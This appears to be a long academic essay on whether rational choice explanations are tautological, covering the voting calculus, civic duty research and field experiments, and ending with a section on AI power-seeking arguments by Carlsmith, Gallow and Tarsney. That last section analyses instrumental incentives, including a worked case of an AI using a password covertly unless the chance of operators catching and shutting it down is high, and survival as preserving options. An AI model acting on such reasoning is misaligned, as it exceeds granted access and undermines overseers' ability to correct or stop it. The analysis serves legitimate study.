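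In 1968 William Riker and Peter Ordeshook added a term to the equation, making it R = PB − C + D. D is the satisfaction of voting itself, which might come from doing one's duty, affirming one's loyalty to the political system or standing up for a party. If voting gives a woman $6 worth of satisfaction and costs her $5, she votes even if her vote has no chance of deciding the election.

The new term explains turnout but makes the rest of the equation nearly irrelevant. Because PB is worth a fraction of a cent, R is almost equal to D − C, so people vote when the satisfaction of voting is worth more than the trouble. If a theorist's only evidence of D is turnout, he can conclude that everyone who voted got more than $5 of satisfaction and everyone who stayed at home got less, and no turnout figure could contradict him. Geys writes that this kind of explanation is bound to be tautological unless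 theorists can identify why some people want to express themselves by voting and others don't. Dowding quotes the political theorist Brian Barry, who objected that D leaves no room for an economic model "to come between the premises and the phenomenon to be explained". The model would have to add something between the premise that people like voting and the fact that they vote.

Riker and Ordeshook anticipated the charge. They accepted that the assumption that people are rational is "close to tautological" if "rational" means only choosing what one ranks higher. Downs had avoided this by counting only the goals that a theorist names as appropriate to politics, but Riker and Ordeshook thought it unwise for a theorist who wants to describe people to impose goals on them. They defended the broad definition on the grounds that it still implies that people calculate about their actions and that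 others can understand the calculations.

This defence doesn't work, because the broad definition does not imply that people calculate. A man who votes out of habit, without thinking, also does what he ranks higher under that definition. The claim that voters calculate is a separate psychological claim and needs evidence. Riker and Ordeshook did look for some. They mainly wanted to show that voters respond to how close an election is, and they measured duty with survey questions rather than inferring it from turnout. Critics of the duty term, D, therefore have a stronger case against a theorist who infers duty from voting than against Riker and Ordeshook, although the two did introduce the term after the original equation had failed.

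Looking back on the article, Ordeshook (2006) complained of a double standard, in which people accuse a theorist of turning rationality into a tautology for explaining voting by a private satisfaction, but accuse nobody of it for saying that someone walked into a restaurant because she was hungry.

He is right that there is nothing suspicious about private motives. But people who explain a visit to a restaurant by hunger also know other things about hunger. They expect the customer to have gone some hours without food, to stop eating when she is full and to walk past the same restaurant after a large lunch. If the only evidence of her hunger were that she went in, the explanation would be as empty as the critics say D is, since she might have gone in to meet a friend. Duty could be as good an explanation as hunger if theorists connected it to other behaviour. For example, someone who votes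 from duty should still turn out when her candidate is certain to win.

### Repairs without a duty term

Other theorists tried to explain turnout without D. In 1974 John Ferejohn and Morris Fiorina suggested that voters don't know the probabilities and choose the option with the smallest worst possible regret, a rule called minimax regret. Suppose again that voting costs $5. If a woman votes and her vote makes no difference, she regrets the $5. If she stays at home and her vote would have decided the election, she regrets losing B, less the $5 she saved. Her worst possible regret is therefore $5 if she votes and B − $5 if she doesn't, so she votes whenever the result is worth more than $10 to her. (Counting ties changes the threshold a little.) The threshold falls from $50 million to $10 because the calculation no longer includes P.

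Turnout depends on P, the probability that one vote decides the election, which minimax regret says voters ignore. Dowding reports that 28 of 33 studies found higher turnout in closer elections. Geys describes a voter who stays at home because she has no preference between the two main parties. Under minimax regret, she must vote as soon as a tiny party that she detests enters the race, in case it wins by one vote. Geys also notes that most people don't insure themselves against floods and earthquakes, even when the insurance is sold at a loss, and it is odd to suppose that they become so much more cautious on election day. Minimax regret might even keep them from voting, since they could be killed on the way to the polls. It is probably wrong about why most people vote, but critics could show this with evidence from elections and insurance. They could not do the same for a duty term inferred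 from turnout.

Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, kept expected utility and P, the chance of deciding the election, but assumed that voters care about other people. Suppose a voter thinks the better candidate would be worth $50 to each of 300 million people, and she values a stranger's dollar as much as a cent of her own. The result is then worth $150 million to her. If she has a one in ten million chance of deciding it, her vote has an expected value of $15, which is more than the $5 cost of voting. In a country a tenth of the size, the result would be worth $15 million to her, but her chance of deciding it would be about ten times greater, so her vote would still be worth about $15. This is why they conclude that substantial turnout can be rational even in large electorates.

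The proposal has consequences researchers can check, such as lower turnout in less important elections, but it also includes a number that a theorist could adjust to fit the results. If he chose one cent in the dollar because it made the sum come out right, he would be bringing back D under another name. He could instead take the figure from experiments like Andreoni and Miller's, in which students decided how much to give to strangers, and then see whether it predicts turnout. Dowding is sceptical because he doubts that the winner makes enough difference to people's lives, and because few people mention the chance of deciding the election when they explain why they vote.

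Some defenders accept that the formula can't explain how many people vote and claim only that it predicts changes. Turnout should rise when P or B rises and fall when C rises. Dowding finds some support for this, strongest for costs. Turnout is higher where the state registers voters automatically or holds elections at weekends, and lower where there are literacy tests. The evidence on P is weaker. Seven studies found higher turnout in smaller electorates, where each vote counts for more, but six did not.

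Researchers have good evidence that the closeness of an election affects turnout, but this is poor evidence that voters multiply P by B. For the voter to whom the result is worth $10,000 (B), a rise in her chance of deciding it (P) from one in ten million to one in 1.5 million adds only a little over half a cent to the expected value of her vote. Under the formula, only people who were already within that amount of voting should change their minds. A noticeable rise in turnout must therefore have some other cause. Voters may greatly overestimate their chances, as one survey researcher found, or the parties may campaign harder when the race is tight, as Dowding says they do.

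### Rational choice as a framework

Johnson concedes that there is a "kernel of truth" in the book, because theorists had refined their models much faster than they had tested them. But he rejects the charge of theorising after the fact. He thinks the thin concept of rationality is "nearly empty" and nearly useless for empirical research until a theorist specifies people's goals, their attitude to risk, what they know and the rules they act under. Different models will specify these differently and may contradict one another, but they share a research tradition, a term Johnson takes from the philosopher Larry Laudan for a family of theories with common commitments.

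Newton's second law of motion, that force equals mass times acceleration, predicts nothing until a physicist specifies the forces, and nobody objects to the law for that reason. But physicists use the same formula for gravity to explain a falling apple, the Moon's orbit and the tides, so an error in one case would show up in the others. Rational choice theorists can defend their theory in the same way if they keep their assumptions the same from one case to the next. A duty to vote that appears only in models of voting doesn't meet this condition, because an error in it would not show up in other cases.

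Johnson also argues that a failed explanation does not refute the assumption of rationality. The theorist concludes that she got the goals or the information wrong, and starts again. This is logically sound because, as Dasgupta and colleagues said, scientists always test a hypothesis together with other assumptions. But if failures never count against the assumption of rationality, successes can't count in its favour, because it would have survived whatever happened. Johnson doesn't discuss this consequence. A successful explanation supports the particular model used, since that model could have failed.

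Green's own example of an alternative explanation shows how this can go wrong. He and a colleague studied white Americans' opposition to court-ordered busing, which moved children between schools to end racial segregation. They found that self-interest had little to do with people's opinions about busing but a good deal to do with who joined protests. Green inferred that people think differently when they form an opinion than when they decide how to act.

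Johnson thought that rational choice theory could do better. People give up almost nothing by stating an opinion in a survey, he wrote, and someone who opposes busing may gain standing by telling friends and family what she answered. She may also see busing as a sign that the government will interfere in her own life next. All of this is plausible, but Johnson proposed it after reading the result, and he could easily have explained the opposite one. If self-interest had shaped opinions, he could have said that people oppose whatever threatens their families. To his credit, he calls the explanation only a sketch. It would become testable if he added a prediction, such as that people who never discuss surveys with their friends should be less opposed to busing.

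### Judging a theory against its rivals

In 1995 the journal *Critical Review* devoted a double issue to the dispute. *The Rational Choice Controversy* (1996), edited by Jeffrey Friedman, reprinted the essays with a rejoinder by Green and Shapiro. Several contributors argued, as Johnson did, that scientists give up a theory only for a better one. Dennis Chong accepted that rational choice theory had enjoyed "only modest predictive success", but thought it described a powerful mechanism for explaining how people act when their choices affect one another. He complained that Green and Shapiro had merely alluded to culture, institutions and social norms as alternatives, without building them into a theory. Kenneth Shepsle objected that they had compared rational choice theory with an ideal rather than with a concrete competitor.

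Johnson applied this to the null hypothesis. He argued that critics would need a stock of well-founded alternative mechanisms to state a credible null, and he called the belief that they had such a stock "wishful thinking". His example was research on political culture, whose own advocates doubted how well founded it was.

The argument is a good reason to keep rational choice theory until something can replace it, but a poor reason to think that a given model has explained anything. Weather forecasters compare their forecasts with the rule that tomorrow will be like today. That rule is not a theory of weather, but a forecaster who can't predict better than it does can't claim to understand the weather. Similarly, a model of turnout can predict worse than the rule that people who voted last time will vote again, even if nobody has a general theory of habit. The thin theory fits every result,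 so it can never fit worse than a rival, and its defenders learn nothing from the comparison.

Other contributors attacked Green and Shapiro's standards themselves. Fiorina, who helped invent the minimax regret account, said that if those standards prevailed, hardly anyone in political science could claim to have made an empirical contribution. Daniel Diermeier said the standards conflicted with modern philosophy of science and with what researchers do in the most successful sciences.

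Fiorina may well have been right that the rest of political science shares the problem, but that does not help rational choice theory. Diermeier's point is stronger, since physicists do keep theories that conflict with some observations. For decades they kept Newton's theory of gravity although Mercury's orbit did not quite match it. But they could calculate from the theory where the planet should have been, so they knew how large the mismatch was. They could not have done this with a theory that fit any possible orbit.

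Green and Shapiro had a harder time in the argument over domain restriction. Some defenders of the theory say that it can't explain why people go to the polls but can explain how they vote once there. The theory itself gives a reason for this restriction, though it resembles the retreats that the book condemns. Going to the polls takes time and effort, which a tiny chance of deciding the election doesn't justify. In the booth, marking one name takes no more effort than marking another, so even a tiny chance gives a voter reason to mark the name she prefers. The same reasoning doesn't extend to learning about the candidates beforehand, which takes time. Downs concluded that rational voters would mostly remain ignorant, and this worried him more than turnout did.

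Johnson argues that critics can't tell an arbitrary restriction from a reasonable one without a fairly general theory of when each mechanism applies, which is the kind of theory Green and Shapiro had advised against. He adds that rationality should take priority among the mechanisms, because people can't make sense of one another's actions without attributing mostly consistent beliefs and desires to them. This last argument supports much less than he needs. Somebody who votes because she thinks she ought to also has consistent beliefs and desires, and others understand her easily without supposing that she multiplied her chance of deciding the election by the benefit of her side winning.

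Johnson is right that a reasonable restriction needs some theory behind it, but one sentence of theory can be enough. Geys describes an argument from *The Ethical Voter*, a 1975 article by Robert Goodin and Kevin Roberts, that people act on ethical preferences when little is at stake or their own action has little effect, and on selfish ones when the stakes and their influence are both high. This specifies in advance where self-interest should fail to explain behavior. On this account, people in a large electorate would vote ethically, but a committee member with the deciding vote on her own salary would vote selfishly.

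In the 1995 debate, John Ferejohn and Debra Satz defended the search for universal explanations in social science. But they allowed that universalism may be partial, with the same causal mechanism governing action only in certain kinds of choice. That is not far from what Green and Shapiro had recommended, though the two sides valued generality differently. Theorists would still have to say which kinds of choice these are before looking at the results.

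### What the two sides came to share

Friedman took an intermediate position in his introduction to the debate. He thought the exchange supported Green and Shapiro's claim that rational choice theory had produced no new and empirically sustainable findings about politics, if one accepted their definition of such findings. But he did not accept their emphasis on prediction, and preferred to ask whether the theory applies to a particular case, meaning whether the people in it reasoned as the model supposes. The original account of turnout does badly on that test because voters rarely say they expect to decide the election.

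The debate continued after Green and Shapiro's rejoinder, "Pathologies Revisited". In *The Empirical Content of Rational Choice Theory*, Cox (1999) read them as claiming that the theory had produced virtually no new propositions that had survived careful testing, and that a successful version would be no more universal than the modest theories they favoured. He replied to the first claim that their book was better designed to illustrate bad methods than to prove that good results didn't exist, and that some confirmed findings did belong specifically to rational choice theory. This is a reasonable objection to such a sweeping claim, although Green and Shapiro had chosen areas where the theory's own supporters thought it was doing well.

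Cox also maintained that rational choice theory is, in one sense, more universal than its predecessors. The thin theory is certainly universal, since it covers voters, legislators and twitching machines. But on Johnson's account, theorists can't explain anything with it until they add goals, and goals that suit voters may not suit legislators. Each model that makes predictions might then apply about as widely as the theories Green and Shapiro wanted. Whether it applies more widely depends on how many of the added assumptions theorists can carry over from one subject to another, which no general argument about rationality can settle.

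Hindmoor (2010), in *'Major Combat Operations Have Ended'?*, writes that attitudes to rational choice theory fundamentally divided political scientists in the 1990s. He found that critics had since refined their objections, and that changes in how people practised and defended the theory had created more common ground.

Dowding's discussion of D illustrates this milder defence. He agrees with the critics that the thin theory doesn't specify what anyone wants, and writes that "individuals maximise their utility by definition". If a woman does her duty, doing it is part of her utility function. He regards this as a convention that helps researchers interpret behaviour and build models, and he criticises writers who confuse it with the claim that people are selfish. He thinks models that include duty still yield predictions. For instance, if people's sense of obligation declines, fewer of them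 should take part in politics.

Researchers can test that prediction only if they can find out, without looking at turnout, whether the sense of obligation has declined. Dowding thinks they can, and that surveys already show duty to be the most effective motive for getting people to vote. He expects psychology and evolutionary theory to do better than the equation at explaining why people feel this duty. But he doubts that this question belongs to political science, except as a branch of political psychology, and thinks political scientists need only study the conditions that make turnout higher in some elections than in others.

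## How have preferences been measured apart from the behaviour they explain?

Social scientists have used four methods to establish people's preferences without relying on the behaviour they want to explain. They assume a goal in advance, ask people what they care about, pay them so that they want a particular thing, or run an experiment that changes their reasons for acting. Dowding's prediction about a weakening sense of duty depends on a method of this kind.

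### Assuming a goal in advance

A theorist who names a goal before looking at the behaviour can turn out to be wrong. The assumption that people want only money for themselves failed to predict behaviour in the ultimatum game, in Andreoni and Miller's experiment and in elections, so the tautology charge does not apply to it.

The tautology charge can return when a theorist replaces a refuted assumption about people's goals. The philosopher Daniel Hausman points out in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* that rational choice theory doesn't specify any aims that everybody must have, so the theorist can't use it to find a new goal. If he takes the new goal from the result that refuted the old one, the charge applies to his choice of assumption instead of his explanation.

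### Asking people about duty

Researchers can ask people whether they feel a duty to vote, but the answers are hard to interpret. *Civic Duty and Voter Turnout* (Blais and Achen, 2018) reports that more than 90 per cent of respondents in two Canadian provinces agreed that every citizen has a duty to vote. An answer that nearly everyone gives can't explain why some people vote and others don't. *Measuring the civic duty to vote* (Blais and Galais, 2016) traces the problem partly to the wording. One common question asks how important it is for a good citizen to vote, so people may describe what society expects rather than what they believe. Other questions ask people to agree or disagree with a statement, and people tend to agree with whatever the interviewer reads out.

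Even so, surveys can test the voting equation term by term. In *The calculus of voting*, Blais, Young and Lapp (2000) asked voters specific questions about B, P and C during the 1995 referendum in Quebec and the 1996 provincial election in British Columbia. They also asked about duty, the term (D) that theorists had added to save the equation. B, P and C all mattered, but only among people whose sense of duty was fairly weak. Duty was the most powerful motive. They concluded that the rational choice model is useful only at the margins of the norm that people should vote.

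Blais and Achen tried to discourage people from claiming a duty to vote that they didn't feel, by offering them an attractive alternative. They told respondents that some people feel they should vote in every election, however they feel about the candidates, while others feel free to vote or not. They then asked whether voting is "first and foremost" a duty or a choice. The respondents were a panel of 1,200 Americans whom a polling company surveyed five times around the 2008 presidential election. Half called voting a duty and half a choice.

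Blais and Achen (2012), in *Taking Civic Duty Seriously*, recorded people's sense of duty in January, ten months before the election, and asked them in October how much they cared who won. They compared the results with those of a panel in British Columbia and Quebec that answered the same question about duty around the 2008 Canadian election. The table shows the percentage of each group who said afterwards that they had voted.

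| Panel | Sense of duty | Cared little or not at all who won | Cared a lot who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | 16 | 73 |
| United States | Strong | 81 | 92 |
| Canada | None | 17 | 76 |
| Canada | Strong | 71 | 92 |

Duty and caring about the result each raise turnout greatly, but together they raise it little more than either does alone. Riker and Ordeshook's equation adds D to the other terms, so caring about the result should increase a dutiful person's inclination to vote as much as anyone else's. Blais and Achen instead think that someone who believes she ought to vote will go whether or not she cares who wins, so she stays at home only if neither motive is strong enough. The chance that she stays at home is then the chance that duty is not enough to make her vote, multiplied by the chance that her interest in the result is not enough.

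The figures fit this account well. Among Americans with no sense of duty, 84 per cent of those who cared little stayed at home, compared with 27 per cent of those who cared a lot, so caring cut abstention to about a third. If it does the same among people with a strong sense of duty, their abstention should fall from 19 per cent to 6 per cent, and it fell to 8 per cent. The same calculation for Canada predicts 8 per cent, which is the actual figure. A standard statistical model of turnout, which adds the effects of duty and caring, predicts that only about 1 per cent of people with both motives would have stayed at home in either country.

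The American comparison is less reliable than the percentages suggest, because only about ten people, or about 1 per cent of the sample, had a strong sense of duty and cared little who won. The Canadian sample had about forty such people, but interviewers asked them about duty only a week before the election. Blais and Achen found the same pattern in Japan and in older American surveys that checked people's answers against official voting records.

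They also tested whether "duty" was another name for an interest in politics. Duty did not predict whether people talked about politics or gave money to candidates. Interest in politics predicted both, but unlike duty, it did not weaken the effect that caring about the result had on turnout. They cite a 1994 study by Stephen Knack, who found that rain kept people with a weak sense of duty away from the polls but had no detectable effect on people with a strong one. These findings connect duty to other behaviour, as hunger is connected to other behaviour, whereas a duty inferred from turnout has no such connections.

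François and Gergaud (2019), in *Is civic duty the solution to the paradox of voting?*, avoided questionnaires by using blood donation as a sign of civic duty. They found that it strongly predicted turnout, and that the results were even stronger when they included donations of plasma and platelets, which take more of the donor's time. Lip service is less of a problem with an act like giving blood than with a survey answer, and people don't give blood because they remember voting. But blood donation may also measure other things, such as health. Healthy people are more likely to be able to give blood and to get to a polling station, which could explain part of the connection even if duty had no effect.

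### Whether voting causes the sense of duty

If people decide whether they have a duty to vote by remembering whether they voted last time, their answers are not independent of their behaviour. *Beyond rationalization* (Galais and Blais, 2016) quotes Dowding's suspicion that habitual voters cite civic duty because they can't explain their voting in any other way. Asking about duty before an election does not remove the problem, since most people have voted or abstained in earlier elections.

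Galais and Blais surveyed the same people repeatedly to test whether those with a stronger sense of duty were more likely to vote later, given whether they had voted before, and whether those who had voted before had a stronger sense of duty later, given how strong it had been at the start. Among 2,141 Canadians, both were true. A rise of one standard deviation in earlier duty went with a rise of 0.19 standard deviations in later turnout, and the effect of earlier turnout on later duty was 0.15. Among 2,569 Spaniards, earlier duty predicted later voting, but earlier voting did not predict later duty.

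They also looked at people who had just become old enough to vote and so had no earlier vote to justify. Among young Canadians, the estimated chance of voting was 54 per cent for those with a low sense of duty and 70 per cent for those with the strongest. In Spain the figures were 57 and 82 per cent. This is their cleanest test, but it included only 32 Canadians and 83 Spaniards.

Other panels also suggest that voting changes the sense of duty only slightly. Blais and Achen found that Americans who abstained in 1972 and voted in 1976 were only 2 percentage points more likely to express a sense of duty afterwards. Feitosa and Galais (2020), in *How Stable is the Sense of Civic Duty to Vote?*, followed 1,524 British people through nine surveys over five years. They estimated the stability of people's sense of duty from one survey to the next at between 0.92 and 1, where 1 means complete stability.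 Even among people who switched between voting and abstaining from one general election to the next, the estimate was 0.83 after the second election.

Stability alone is weak evidence that duty causes voting, because someone who always votes and tells herself it is from duty would also give the same answer every time. The people whose behaviour changed are more informative, since their answers mostly stayed the same. There was still some rationalisation. Blais and Achen's estimate of the effect of duty rose from 2.05 to 3.71 on their model's scale when they used the answers from October instead of January, as one would expect if people who had decided to vote were starting to call it a duty. The estimates are too imprecise to show how much of this happened.

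So Barry was wrong if he meant that nothing could count against explaining voting by duty, because people who called voting a duty in January could have stayed at home in November as often as everyone else. But part of his objection still holds, because "people vote because they believe they should" is a short explanation. Blais and Achen accept that it would be more compelling with an account of where the belief comes from and whether the same people also feel a duty to pay taxes or serve in the army.

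### Paying people to want something

In a 1976 article, *Experimental economics*, the economist Vernon Smith set out a method for creating preferences in the laboratory, which he called induced value. Suppose an experimenter promises to pay a buyer $5 for the first token she acquires, $3 for the second and $1 for the third, and lets her buy tokens from other participants. The tokens have no other use. At a price of $2 she gains $3 on the first token and $1 on the second, but would lose $1 on the third, so she should buy two. At a price of $4 she should buy one. The experimenter therefore knows her demand for tokens before she buys any.

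The experimenter doesn't need to know how much the subject likes money. If he pays her R(q) for q tokens and each token costs her p, she gains R(q) − pq. Any utility function that rises with money ranks the possible quantities in the same order as this gain, so she does best by buying tokens until the next one would bring in less than it costs.

Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, set out the conditions under which payment controls preferences. The basic condition, nonsatiation, is that an autonomous person who can choose at no cost between two options that differ only in how much money they bring will always choose the one that brings more. Effort counts as a cost, so a participant who finds the auction tedious may not bother to make a trade that would earn her a few cents. Experimenters therefore pay a small commission on each trade,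 5 cents in Smith's examples, and make the rewards large compared with the difficulty of the task. They still can't observe the effort, so they know how much money she earns but not what it is worth to her after the effort of earning it.

Smith calls a person autonomous if she cares only about her own reward. Experimenters can't make people stop caring about one another, so they usually tell each participant only her own payments, which keeps her from comparing them with anyone else's. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, by contrast, students knew exactly what each decision would give the other person. The payments determined how much money each student could give away, but did not determine how much she wanted to give.

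When the conditions hold, payment makes it much harder for a theorist to explain away a failed prediction. The economist Kenneth Arrow had concluded that in a market where demand keeps rising, prices would always stay below the level at which buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer. Smith tested this on 27 Stanford undergraduates and 47 schoolteachers. He made some of them buyers and raised what the tokens were worth to buyers from one trading period to the next. In each group, nearly all of the first fifteen trades were at or below that level, as Arrow had predicted. By the fifth period in one group and the sixth in the other, most prices were above it.

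Smith had set the value of every token, so nobody could save Arrow's prediction by suggesting that the buyers had come to like tokens more. He attributed the failure to the traders' expectations. After several periods of rising prices, sellers asked for more and buyers agreed to pay it. This is plausible, but Smith did not control what the traders believed, and he inferred their expectations partly from the prices he was explaining. Paying subjects therefore meets the tautology charge for preferences, but a similar question remains about beliefs.

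Inducing preferences with payments also answers the tautology charge only for the people and choices in the experiment. Smith assumed that laboratory results would hold elsewhere in similar conditions, but he treated this as something to test in each case. The method can show whether a theory of markets works when people want money, but it can't show what they want when nobody is paying them, which is the difficulty in explaining voting.

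### Changing people's reasons to vote

Donald Green and Ian Shapiro had criticised rational choice theorists, and Green later helped to run an experiment on this problem. In *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008) randomly assigned 80,000 Michigan households to four groups of 20,000 and sent each group a different letter before a primary election in August 2006. They compared these households with 100,000 that received nothing.

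All the letters urged people to do their civic duty and vote. Turnout was 29.7 per cent in households that received no letter and 31.5 per cent in those whose letter said nothing more. It was 32.2 per cent where the letter added that researchers would be studying who voted, and 34.5 per cent where it listed whether members of the household had voted in earlier elections. The last letter also listed the neighbours' records and promised to send everyone an updated list after the election. Turnout in the households that received it was 37.8 per cent, 8.1 percentage points higher than in those that received no letter.

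The households without a letter showed how many people would have voted anyway, which gave the researchers the kind of null hypothesis that Green and Shapiro had demanded. The researchers had also divided D into the satisfaction of following a norm and the outside pressure to follow it, and designed the letters to increase the pressure step by step. If turnout had been the same in every group, that would have counted against their claim that pressure matters. It mattered that they had said this beforehand, because a theorist could easily have explained a decline afterwards by saying that people resent being watched and stay at home in protest. According to J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised experiments, many of the households that received their neighbours' records did phone to ask to be taken off the mailing list.

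The experiment probably changed people's circumstances more than their preferences. The letter about the neighbours gave people a new reason to vote, and it worked because many of them already cared what their neighbours thought. The letter about duty came closer to changing D, but it raised turnout by only 1.8 points. Duty may have little effect on voting, or a letter may do little to change people's sense of duty. Blais and Achen, whose results support the second explanation, doubt that an experimenter can do more than remind people of a duty they already feel.

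The results also don't explain why nearly 30 per cent of people voted without receiving a letter. The experiment answers the tautology charge for a claim about what raises turnout, but a theorist who attributes their votes to a sense of duty still needs separate evidence of that duty.

### Preferences as states of mind or summaries of choice

A survey of people's sense of duty can provide evidence about their preferences only if a preference is something other than a pattern of choices. Behaviourists, in Dietrich and List's sense, hold that a preference is just a pattern of choices. Hausman quotes Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who wrote in 2008 that in the standard approach "the terms 'utility maximization' and 'choice' are synonymous". On this view, a woman's statement that she has a duty to vote would not be evidence that she prefers voting to staying at home, and only her vote would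 be.

One argument for this position is that people can be wrong or insincere about themselves. Blais and Achen estimated in 2012 that only about three in four Americans who claimed a strong duty to vote really meant it.

Hausman, like Dietrich and List, objects that people have preferences between things they never choose between, and he argues that game theory depends on such preferences. He models a scene from *Pride and Prejudice* as a game in which Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth. To predict what Darcy will do, a game theorist needs to know that he would rather she accepted than refused, but only Elizabeth can choose between accepting and refusing.

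Some economists reply that a preference summarises what a person would choose if she could. Hausman answers that nobody can observe a choice that never takes place. If King Charles could decide whether the United States stayed in NATO, a forecast of his decision would rest on the same evidence as a claim about which outcome he prefers. The forecaster would also have to know what the king believed. If the king had to press a blue button to keep the country in and a red one to take it out, his choice would depend on what he thought each button did.

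Economists' own explanations combine preferences with beliefs in this way. When Donald Trump was elected president, shares in private prisons shot up, because Hillary Clinton had proposed shutting the prisons down. Economists explain this by saying that investors want higher returns and had come to expect them from these shares. They didn't have to infer the desire for higher returns from that day's trading, since the same desire explains how investors react to other news. Hausman can specify the preference independently of the behaviour it explains because he treats it as a lasting state of mind that affects many choices.

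Economists who regard preferences as summaries of choice can't use a survey in this way. They could count ticking "duty" on a questionnaire as a choice, but they would have no reason to expect the tick to predict the vote unless they assumed that something lasting lay behind both. They can make that assumption about rankings, as when they forecast the buyer's next basket of apples and loaves, or when Andreoni and Miller used their students' gifts to predict cooperation.

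Predicting new choices from old ones answers the tautology charge without any claim about the mind, but it doesn't help much with turnout. Suppose a theorist infers from a woman's vote in 2004 that her D was greater than the cost of voting, and predicts that she will vote again in 2008. She probably will, but the rule that people repeat their last choice gives the same prediction without D. To improve on that rule, he could infer her sense of duty from a different choice, as François and Gergaud did with blood donation. Otherwise he has to accept what she says about duty in January as evidence of a state of mind that may lead her to vote in November.

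## Is power useful to an AI system by definition?

Researchers who explained voting by a sense of duty first had to find out who felt the duty. Many people who make arguments about AI try to skip the corresponding step of finding out what a system wants. If power helps with almost any goal, an observer can expect an AI system to want power without knowing its other goals. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith relies on this idea in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), where he writes that power is "almost by definition" extremely useful for accomplishing objectives. He concludes that an AI system pursuing problematic objectives will generally have incentives to gain and keep power, other things being equal.

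A claim that is true by definition can't be used to predict what an AI system will do. Gallow makes this objection to some versions of the thesis that power is useful to an AI system. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs, then power is always worth having, because the definition rules out any cost that could outweigh its benefits. Gallow calls the resulting thesis tautological and therefore uninteresting. Birthday candles that cost nothing are worth having in the same sense, but this gives us no reason to expect AI systems to collect them.

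Carlsmith tries to avoid models of utility maximisation, so his argument doesn't depend on the claim that every agent maximises some utility. Whether it is open to a similar charge of tautology depends on what "power" means.

### Two meanings of power

People sometimes use "power" to mean the ability to get what one wants. How much of this kind of power someone has depends on her goals. A woman who wants only a quiet life has more of it in a cottage than in a government ministry, and an AI system that wants only to be off has the most when it is off. As Gallow points out, an observer who doesn't know a system's goals can't tell what this kind of power would look like for it, or whether it would come at humanity's expense. Predicting that a system will seek such power just means predicting that it will pursue its goals, whatever they are.

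"Power" can also mean the range of outcomes that an agent could bring about, whether or not it wants them. An observer can then judge how much power a password would give a system without knowing the system's goals. In this sense, though, power is not useful by definition. Gallow notes that it takes longer to choose from more options, and that having more options than other people can cause resentment and competition. Somebody may reasonably prefer fewer options, so anyone who claims that having more options serves most goals has to show it.

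### Random goals and wider options

Tarsney tries to show it with a general model. He represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in final outcomes. Each strategy produces a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome. He describes a position in the tree by the set of lotteries the agent can reach from it. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is random, which is meant to represent ignorance about its goals. No outcome is more likely than another to have a high utility, no pattern of utilities is impossible, and the agent is almost certain to care about something.

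On Tarsney's simplest definition, which he calls inclusion, one position gives more power than another if the agent can reach from it every lottery it could reach from the other, and at least one more. He proves (Proposition 1) that a random agent choosing between two such positions is more likely to choose the more powerful one. Suppose an AI system can bring about only outcome A if it leaves a password alone, and either A or B if it uses the password. Half of random agents prefer B, so they use the password. The other half prefer A, which they can have either way. Tarsney assumes agents choose at random between equally good options, so half of this group also use the password, making three quarters in total. The general proof works in the same way. Extra options never make the best option worse, and for any lottery that the wider set adds, some goals would make it better than everything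 in the narrower set.

Interiority is a stricter definition. Every lottery available in the weaker position must lie strictly inside the set available in the stronger one, so that the agent can improve on it in whichever direction it prefers. Suppose that without the password, three outcomes each have a one in three chance, whatever the system does. With the password, it could move up to ten percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. If its utilities for the outcomes are 1, 0.5 and 0, it can raise its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.6 by moving ten points from the worst outcome to the best. A system with any other utilities would gain too, unless it valued all three outcomes equally. According to Tarsney's Proposition 2, a random agent will choose more power of this kind with probability 1.

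These results resemble what economists take for granted about budgets. The buyer of apples and loaves can't do worse with 20 to spend than with 10 at the same prices, because she can still afford every basket she could afford before. Tarsney concedes that his first two propositions might seem too trivial to be interesting, but he denies that they are tautologies, except perhaps in the sense that every mathematical truth is one. Unlike the definition that Gallow criticises, his definitions don't mention the agent's own ends.

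Tarsney gives two reasons to think the propositions matter. One is that they have implications for how much risk a system should take to gain power, given its goals. Suppose a system expects a utility of 0.5 without the password and 0.9 with it. If its operators catch it using the password, they will shut it down, which it values at 0. It does best to use the password as long as the chance of being caught is below 4/9.

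Tarsney's other reason is that the definitions cover several of the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom proposed. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which it could probably also have had by surviving and doing nothing, so survival usually gives it more power. Free information can't reduce an agent's options, since the agent can ignore it. Tarsney finds the argument weaker for money, energy and computing capacity, because only an idealised resource would help with every goal.

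These are good reasons, but Proposition 1 depends heavily on power having no downside. In the example, the agents that preferred A used the password only because they chose at random. If using it has even a slight downside for them, none of them will use it, and the proportion of agents using it will fall from three quarters to at most half. Tarsney also accepts that real agents will rarely, if ever, face options that inclusion or interiority can rank, because most actions close off some possibilities. A system that steals computing capacity, for example, may permanently lose its operators' trust.

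### Positions that power cannot rank

To cover more cases, Tarsney sets aside which outcomes an agent controls and considers only how much control it has. Suppose one path lets an agent choose between outcomes A and B, while another gives it an even gamble between C and D. Neither path's options include the other's. But relabeling C as A and D as B turns the second path into an even gamble between A and B, which an agent on the first path could produce by tossing a coin. The first path therefore counts as more powerful.

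Some agents will still prefer the gamble, because they like C and D best. If the four utilities are independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, about 71 per cent of agents will take the path with the choice. Tarsney proves that, under a stricter version of this definition, a random agent is always more likely to choose more power than less, though he doesn't calculate how much more likely.

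His Proposition 5 shows that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other position, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the other three at one in six each.

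An agent that finds one outcome terrible and the rest equally good prefers the position with the veto, which guarantees it a good result. The other position gives it a good result only five times in six. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent among the rest prefers the other position, which gives it a one-half chance of getting that outcome instead of one-third. Whichever position a measure ranks higher, predictions based on it will be wrong if most agents prefer the other one, and we can't infer which type of agent is more common from our ignorance of their goals.

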